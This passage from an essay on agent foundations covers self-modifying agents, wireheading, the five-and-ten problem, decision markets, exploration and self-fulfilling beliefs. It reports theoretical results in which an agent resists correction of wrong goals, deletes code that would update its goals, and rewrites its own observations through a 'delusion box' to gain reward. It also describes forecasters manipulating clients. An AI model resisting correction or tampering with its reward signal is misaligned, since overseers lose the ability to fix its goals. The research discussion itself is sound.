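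Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original goals in the situations it actually reaches. If a possible next policy would do worse after some observation, switching to it has a lower expected value than keeping the present one, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. The agent therefore won't choose it, and the same argument applies at the next step. They assume that neither the agent's goals nor its observations depend directly on the modifications.

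A realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goals. It may also remove any random exploration they built in to keep it from settling on a wrong model of the world, because exploring lowers the utility it currently expects.

### Why goals and beliefs differ

The agent Everitt and colleagues describe can change its policy or its goals, but it always forms beliefs from its history in the same way. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent should protect its beliefs from change.

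There is a good reason to treat changes in desires differently from changes in credences. If a pill would make the pianist content to play badly, her later contentment is no reason to take it now. But she already wants her credences to match the results of her auditions, and they can fail to do so. She can keep that aim while changing how she forms her credences. In terms of expected accuracy, she can keep the scoring rule while evidence changes the probabilities that weight the scores.

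If she used the new credences as weights, she would repeat the hedonistic agent's mistake, and becoming certain of anything would look perfect. But if she ignored how the training would change her later reactions, she would be like the ignorant agent and see no difference between good and bad training.

### What happens when the agent is imperfect

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep their model but study four imperfections in the agent. In the first, the expected value of the agent's choice can fall short of the best available by up to ε. In the others, the agent optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong probabilities, or a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ*.

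The bounds below are for the worst case. The examples use γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so the most an agent can lose is 10, except in the last row, where γ* = 0.99 and the most it can lose is 100. In that row, k is the number of steps over which the agent's own discounting halves the weight of a reward. (The paper's summary omits a minus sign from the corresponding exponent.)

| Imperfection | Bound on the value lost | Example |
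|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short by up to ε | ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 1.94 at step 51, 10 from step 67 |
| Utilities wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Discounting too steep | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*) | 87 |

Steep discounting can cause very large losses, but only the first kind of loss grows over time. It grows exponentially until no value is left. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that replaces its policy at every step, acting well up to a certain step and then as badly as possible forever. With the numbers above, it could act well for 66 steps. Acting badly after that would lose a value of 10, but discounted to the start, that loss is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01, which is within the error that ε allows.

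An agent with slightly wrong beliefs won't do this, because it rejects any change that looks worse by those beliefs. Its losses stay within the same limit, although the proof doesn't show that they shrink.

The contrast with agents that can't modify themselves depends partly on what one assumes about them. A fixed policy could also include a collapse after 66 steps. Tětek and colleagues' bound for an agent that can't modify itself requires it to stay within ε of the best choice in every situation, while the self-modifying agent has to meet that standard only at the start. The harm comes from losing a standard that would otherwise apply again at each step.

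Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that most such agents may do better. They ask whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, but note that its reasoning about those errors would contain errors too. They also find that when ε is zero, Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds with probability 1 but can still fail in cases that have probability 0.

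### Why an agent might keep its eyes open

An agent that never changes its goals might still interfere with its own observations. In 2011 Ring and Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite what it observes. They argued that an agent seeking high rewards would use it to show itself high rewards. An agent that wanted to predict its observations accurately would use it too, because invented observations are easier to predict.

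Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes giving the agent a goal that concerns the world as it models it, not its observations. In his example, the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the value of a hidden on-off variable. The variable follows a repeating cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent can infer it from two other variables that it observes, but it can also overwrite those observations. Its model predicts that it will guess correctly 99 per cent of the time if it keeps observing them and 50 per cent if it overwrites them, so Hibbard concludes that it will keep observing.

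The proposition assumes that the agent has learned an accurate model before it starts to pursue this goal, that the description of the goal matches exactly one variable in the model, and that the world is partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict the variable forever without looking, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general result for agents whose utility depends only on the underlying state of the world.

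Judging by the agent's old model works well here, because that model correctly predicts that blindness would make later guesses worse. Hibbard also describes a case where judging by the old standard does harm. Since the agent's goal depends on its model, its designers may have it update both as it learns. The agent might calculate that these updates would lead it to do worse by its present, approximate goal, and delete the code that makes them. It would then keep the approximate goal permanently, along with any errors in it.

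### What evidence would decide

The best evidence comes from comparing forecasts on questions whose answers the old and new standards both accept. The pianist's 20 auditions gave a clear answer only because she was choosing between two precise hypotheses. If she compared average Brier scores without those hypotheses, and praise really was worthless, she would need about 43 auditions for the expected gap of 0.09 to be twice its standard error.

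She would have to write down both credences before each result and keep either habit from affecting her playing. Otherwise, training that made her gloomier might make her play worse and so appear to improve her forecasts. This is easier to arrange for a program. Its developers can leave the old version in control, run the new version on the same questions, and score both when the answers arrive. The evidence for the new version is strong if it also does better on the questions where the old version expected it to fail, but weak if its lead disappears when someone else chooses the questions.

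Scores can't settle a disagreement about what counts as a result. If the retrained pianist also came to believe that the judges' marks were meaningless, a long record of those marks would count against her new opinions only by her old standard. Trying the training for a month wouldn't solve this, since by then she would judge it with her new opinions. She should write down beforehand which results would make her give it up, and ask someone else to hold her to that.

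## Whether beliefs about options not taken can be tested

The pianist's diary could correct her reactions to praise because it covered auditions with and without praise. It contains nothing about kinds of audition she has never given. Suppose she always plays from the score because she believes that playing from memory would lower her chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.3, when in fact playing from memory would raise it to 0.8. She passes about six auditions in ten, as she expects, so her results give her no reason to change her mind. She would have to play from memory to discover her mistake, and her false belief keeps her from doing so.

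Her accuracy score doesn't drop either. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome under each option someone might choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls a forecast observationally correct if it is right about every option that has some chance of being chosen after the forecast, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the options that have no chance. The pianist's beliefs are observationally but not counterfactually correct, and only observational correctness affects her score.

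Conditional forecasts are still useful, because they can avoid self-defeating predictions. Suppose a government imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 1/2, and distancing always prevents the wave. Then no single probability of a wave is correct, for the same reason that no credence in the sentence on the pianist's card was correct. But the conditional forecast "a wave without distancing, and none with it" is correct. Once the government responds to it by imposing distancing, nobody can check the first half of the forecast.

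### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Even an agent that knows exactly how its world works can misjudge an option it doesn't take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and knows that it will get whichever bill it takes. Before choosing, it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof of such a statement where x is larger than y, and otherwise it takes the 10.

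Let X be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", and let T be the formal system in which the agent searches for proofs. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the 5:

1. Suppose T proves X. The agent finds a proof that the 5 is better, so it takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true as well, because logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the 10.
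3. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves that if X is provable, X is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves X. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent hasn't made a logical error. X is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the 10, so we can't use X to infer what would have happened if it had. More thinking won't help, since the agent would only find the same proof again.

Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks at the shortest proofs first and acts on the first one it finds. In this simple world it takes the 10. But if the world is described by an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the misleading proof can be the shortest.

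Conditional probabilities don't solve the problem. An agent that is certain it will take the 5 can't condition on taking the 10. If it is slightly uncertain, the conditional probabilities are defined but not necessarily sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects that if it went right, it would be insane and the result would be disastrous. If that is why it goes left, it has never considered what the right-hand path is like.

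### Bets that come back

Markets can have the same problem when people use them to make decisions. Suppose a concert hall is choosing between a Chopin programme, which has a 0.8 chance of selling out, and a Liszt programme, which has a 0.6 chance. The managers let people trade bets that pay £1 if a programme sells out, and they cancel all trades on the programme they don't choose. Someone who wants to hear Liszt sells bets on Chopin until the price falls to 50p. Bets on Liszt cost 60p, so the managers choose Liszt, and the manipulator loses nothing because his Chopin trades are cancelled.

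If the managers had chosen Chopin, he would have expected to lose 30p on each bet he sold. An honest trader could expect to gain that 30p by buying at 50p, but only if the price of Chopin then rose above 60p. The decision therefore depends on whether he or the honest trader has more money.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant showed that an agent's own choices can keep its beliefs about an option from being tested. His agent uses the prices of a logical inductor to choose between the 5 and the 10. One trader starts with most of the wealth and bets that the 10 would turn out badly, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 are accurate, and its bets about the 10 are void because the agent didn't take it. The trader therefore loses no money and can do the same the next day. The inductor still satisfies the logical induction criterion,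 so the criterion doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever take the 10.

A forecaster may understate a good option's chances even if he cares only about accuracy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) retells an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a client wants a certain result and can choose between an option with a 0.5 chance of producing it and one with a 0.25 chance. If the forecaster is honest, the client takes the first option, and the forecaster's expected Brier inaccuracy is 0.25. If he says the first option has only a 0.2 chance, the client takes the second, and the forecaster's expected inaccuracy falls to 0.1875 because the second option's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the client always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single forecaster reliably honest.

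*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the usual solution, which is to give every option some chance of being chosen. One way to score the forecaster is to divide his score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If option k has probability φₖ and would give him a score of sₖ, his expected total is

Σ φₖ · (sₖ/φₖ) = Σ sₖ.

The probabilities cancel in the forecaster's expected score, so he gains nothing by influencing them. But a client who takes a bad option one time in a hundred has to multiply the score by 100 when she does. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities lead to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses. The client must also sometimes take an option she thinks is bad.

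### Trying options at random

The same remedy for a single agent is called epsilon-exploration. The agent takes each action with some small probability ε, whatever it believes. The trader who disparages the 10 then loses money whenever the agent tries it. Garrabrant's agent eventually takes the 10 in all but a small share of rounds, which depends on ε.

The agent must not be able to predict its own trials. If it could, it might treat "taking the 10 during a trial" as a separate case and learn nothing about taking the 10 at other times. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes an agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

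An agent may be right to leave a belief untested, because a trial can do more harm than its result can make up for. Suppose the pianist is 90 per cent sure that her chance of passing from memory is 0.3 and gives the remaining 10 per cent to its being 0.8. On average she expects 0.35, so playing from memory at a real audition lowers her expected chance of passing by 0.25 from the 0.6 she would otherwise have. Knowing the truth would raise that chance by an average of 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, at each later audition. Even if one trial revealed the truth, which it wouldn't, she would need at least 13 more auditions to make up for the loss. An agent that might do something irreversible in a trial may have reason not to run even one.

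A more basic difficulty is that a forced trial may not resemble a deliberate choice. If the pianist tosses a coin on the morning of the audition and has to play from memory, she won't have prepared for it. She will probably fail and become more confident that playing from memory is a bad idea. Demski and Garrabrant give the opposite case, in which a trial makes a bad option look good. A man applying to be a security guard meets an interviewer who can tell whether he is the kind of person who steals. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or regards it as a freak event, but the man wouldn't get the job if he stole as a matter of policy.

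Garrabrant's post has a similar case. Suppose, for example, that the agent gets the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the $5 bill. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, and the agent takes the bill it favours less in 1 per cent of rounds.

| What the agent usually takes | Payoff in a normal round | Payoff when it tries the other bill |
|---|---|---|
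| The 5 | $104 | $109 |
| The 10 | $11 | $6 |

In both rows, taking the 10 earns $5 more, because the predictor can't foresee the trials. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and ends up with $11 a round instead of $104. A causal decision theorist could say that the trials were accurate, since taking the 10 adds $5 to what the agent would otherwise have received. But the agent never learns from the trials what it would get by usually taking the 5, which it needs to know to choose a policy.

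### Learning which beliefs make themselves true

Untested options are a particular problem for FixDT, which requires an agent to hold only beliefs that remain correct once held, and to choose the best of these. To do this, the agent needs an accurate map from its credences to the facts they would produce. It could easily learn this map if it could observe the chance that results from each credence, but it sees only what happens after the credence it adopts. Demski argues that it therefore can't learn the true map in general.

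Suppose a robot wants its motor to be on. Under the true map from the robot's credence that the motor will turn on to the chance that it will, 0 and 1 are both fixed points, so if the robot is certain of either outcome, that outcome happens. The robot gives a weight of 1/2 to this map and 1/2 to a false one, under which the chance is always half the credence. At a credence of 1, the true map gives a chance of 1 and the false one gives 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the robot concludes that being certain the motor will turn on would be a mistake. At a credence of 0, both maps give a chance of 0. If the robot settles there, the motor stays off, as it would under either map, and the robot never learns which map is true.

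Whether it has to settle there depends on how the true map behaves near the good fixed point. A fixed point is attracting if a nearby credence produces a chance closer to the point than the credence was, and repelling if the chance is further away. For example, suppose the motor's true chance of turning on at credence q is 2q − q². A credence of 0.9 then produces a chance of 0.99, so 1 is attracting. If the chance is q² instead, a credence of 0.9 produces 0.81, so 1 is repelling. For both maps, the table gives the highest credence the robot can consider stable.

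| Weight on the true map | Good point attracts (chance 2q − q²) | Good point repels (chance q²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the good point repels, even the slightest weight on the false hypothesis removes it. If it attracts, a robot that starts with equal weights can adopt a credence of 0.5. The motor then turns on with chance 0.75, whereas the chance would be 0.25 under the false hypothesis. If the motor turns on, conditionalizing raises the weight on the true map to 0.75, and the robot can move to a credence of 0.83.

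However, there is a 25 per cent chance that the motor stays off the first time, which lowers the weight on the true map to 0.25. The only stable credence is then 0, and the robot is stuck there. Including later rounds, the robot has about a 28 per cent chance of ever getting stuck. An attracting fixed point is therefore easier to learn, but the robot can still fail to learn it.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied to Demski that learning the attracting points may be enough. In her sketch, an agent observes two systems, each of which can be in one of two positions. It controls one of them, while the other behaves like a fair coin, and it doesn't know which is which. If it has credence q that the system it controls will be in a certain position, the chance that it will is

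1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2q − 1),

which makes 0 and 1 attracting. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, the agent can settle on a credence of about 0.68 for the first system. If it controls that system, the chosen position will come up about 85 per cent of the time, and otherwise half the time, so it can find out. In this example there is a credence other than 1/2 that it can adopt however little weight it gives to the truth, so it can't get trapped like the robot. If the formula used a cube instead of a cube root, 0 and 1 would repel, and the agent's only stable credence would be 1/2.

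Demski accepts that attracting points may be learnable but objects that they can be terrible while the repelling ones are wonderful. He imagines a news network whose honest forecasts of bank runs are always about 5 per cent too low, because each forecast causes a few more runs. Its reporters keep raising their forecasts to match the results. A designer could build an agent's motors to shift its credences towards better outcomes, which would make the good points attract. But part of the decision would then happen in the motors, and the designer might as well build them to select the best action directly.

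Kosoy's reply is convincing for an agent's own body, because an engineer can choose how a motor responds, but it is less convincing for banks and auditions. It also does not cover Leap, where Bob's chance of success always equals his credence that he will succeed, so no fixed point attracts or repels.

### Making hypotheses pay for control

The strongest positive result takes a different approach. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces a series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. They don't define what the other options would have paid. Instead of betting on those, hypotheses bid for the right to choose:

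1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Its bid is the promise, or its current wealth if that is lower.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. Over time each one's allowance adds up without limit, but the average total paid out per round shrinks to zero.

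Suppose the $5 counts as a reward of 0.5 and the $10 as 1. One hypothesis recommends the 5 and promises 0.5, and another recommends the 10 and promises 1. Once the second has slightly more than 0.5 in allowances, it outbids the first, pays what it has and receives 1, so it can bid 1 in every later round. A hypothesis can't keep the agent from taking the 10 by predicting a low reward for that choice. It would have to bid more for the 5 than the 5 is worth, and would lose money in every round it won.

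The general criterion has two parts. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have tested it repeatedly, and the total by which its rewards fall short of its promises must keep growing. The criterion compares each hypothesis with its own promises because some hypotheses may face harder tests than others. If the agent tested a good hypothesis only when every option had low rewards and a bad one only when every option had high rewards, the bad one would earn more.

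Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option yields at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, and a hypothesis can efficiently identify the option and the amount, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least that amount. A hypothesis that recommended this option and predicted this amount would never overestimate the reward, so the agent could reject it only finitely many times. The result covers a choice between a fixed reward of 1/2 and an option that yields 1 if the agent's program chooses the fixed reward and 0 otherwise. A perfect reasoner that knew its own choice would contradict itself here. The bidding agent learns to take the 1/2, because the other option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it.

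They also explain why they don't judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more the untaken options would have paid. Suppose the first of two options pays 0.25 plus half the probability that the agent chooses it, and the second pays the same amount plus a quarter of that probability. An agent that always takes the first gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second gets only 0.25 but has no regret, because the first would have paid the same. Minimizing regret would therefore minimize the agent's reward.

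These guarantees hold only in the limit, and the agent maximizes only the reward for its current decision. With one allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. If the hypothesis recommending the 10 is tenth on the list, it needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate 0.5. Replacing n by its square root still meets their conditions and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds, but larger allowances let bad hypotheses make more false promises. After 660 rounds, the bound on the agent's average overestimate is about 0.12, compared with 0.02 for the smaller allowance. The agent must also compute slightly more than any of its hypotheses. And it may have to test a dangerous option repeatedly, as long as some hypothesis has enough allowance left to promise a high reward for it.

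The theory doesn't give the agent true beliefs about the options it didn't take. The criterion even allows the agent's estimates to stay permanently below the rewards it gets. If the reward were accuracy, the theory would support the consequence view. Taking the bribe in the garden lowers Emily's expected inaccuracy over the eleven propositions, so a bidding agent that faced this choice repeatedly would learn to take the bribe.

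### Competing forecasters and longer plans

Hudson has since found a way to avoid random trials by using two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's score is his own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The client judges each option by its most favourable forecast and takes the best one. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose one forecaster again says 0.2 for the first option while the other honestly says 0.5. The client still takes the first option. The liar's expected inaccuracy is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses by 0.09. He also couldn't gain by making the client choose a more predictable option, because this would help his rival just as much.

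Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the best option. In a simple simulated environment, training on this kind of score also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. Forecasters still have only a weak reason to be honest about untaken options, but the client can strengthen it by choosing an option they disagree about whenever such an option exists.

These proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true chances. Competition can therefore stop forecasters from hiding what they know, but it can't provide knowledge that none of them has. If the pianist consulted two teachers who both wrongly expected her to fail when playing from memory, they would agree, and nobody would test their prediction.

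*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* proposes another way to encourage honesty, which is to pay the forecaster according to how well the client does, plus a suitably scaled score for accuracy. This requires the client to say in advance how much every outcome is worth to her.

Other researchers have tried to extend the auction to plans with several steps. Sam Eisenstat and others found a difficulty when later bidders can force a sale. Suppose a plan pays 15 if a coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, so it is worth 10 on average. If the coin lands heads, a rival buys the plan for slightly more than the original bid. If it lands tails, the original bidder is left with 5. The original bidder therefore loses money on average by bidding more than about 5, so the agent may choose a worse plan. Competition among several rivals would push the resale price towards 15 and solve the problem,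 but we can't simply assume in a theorem that those rivals will exist. If bidders may refuse to sell, one that got rich early can keep control and block better plans.

### What would settle the question

No learning method can separate two hypotheses that agree about everything the agent will observe. A guarantee about untaken options can therefore be proved only by having the agent try them or by assuming that they resemble options it has tried. For FixDT, a theorem about repeated choices could show when an agent reaches the best attracting fixed point and put an upper limit on its chance of getting stuck. The robot's 28 per cent shows that giving the truth half the weight is not enough by itself for a guarantee. For the bidding agent, the most useful result would be a bound on its losses after a stated number of rounds that also covers decisions whose effects last beyond the current round.

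Researchers could also test the remedies directly by training programs that start with the belief that a good option is bad. They could give some programs random trials of the option, others trials they can prepare for, and others an auction, then make every program use the option regularly and compare the results with its predictions. If random trials led to worse forecasts than prepared ones, the gap would measure how much the difference between a forced trial and a deliberate choice matters.

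The pianist can do something similar without risking a real audition. She could spend a month preparing to play from memory, just as she would if she had chosen that option, and then play several mock auditions for the first examiner. His verdicts are right only 80 per cent of the time, but they would be about the option she is considering.
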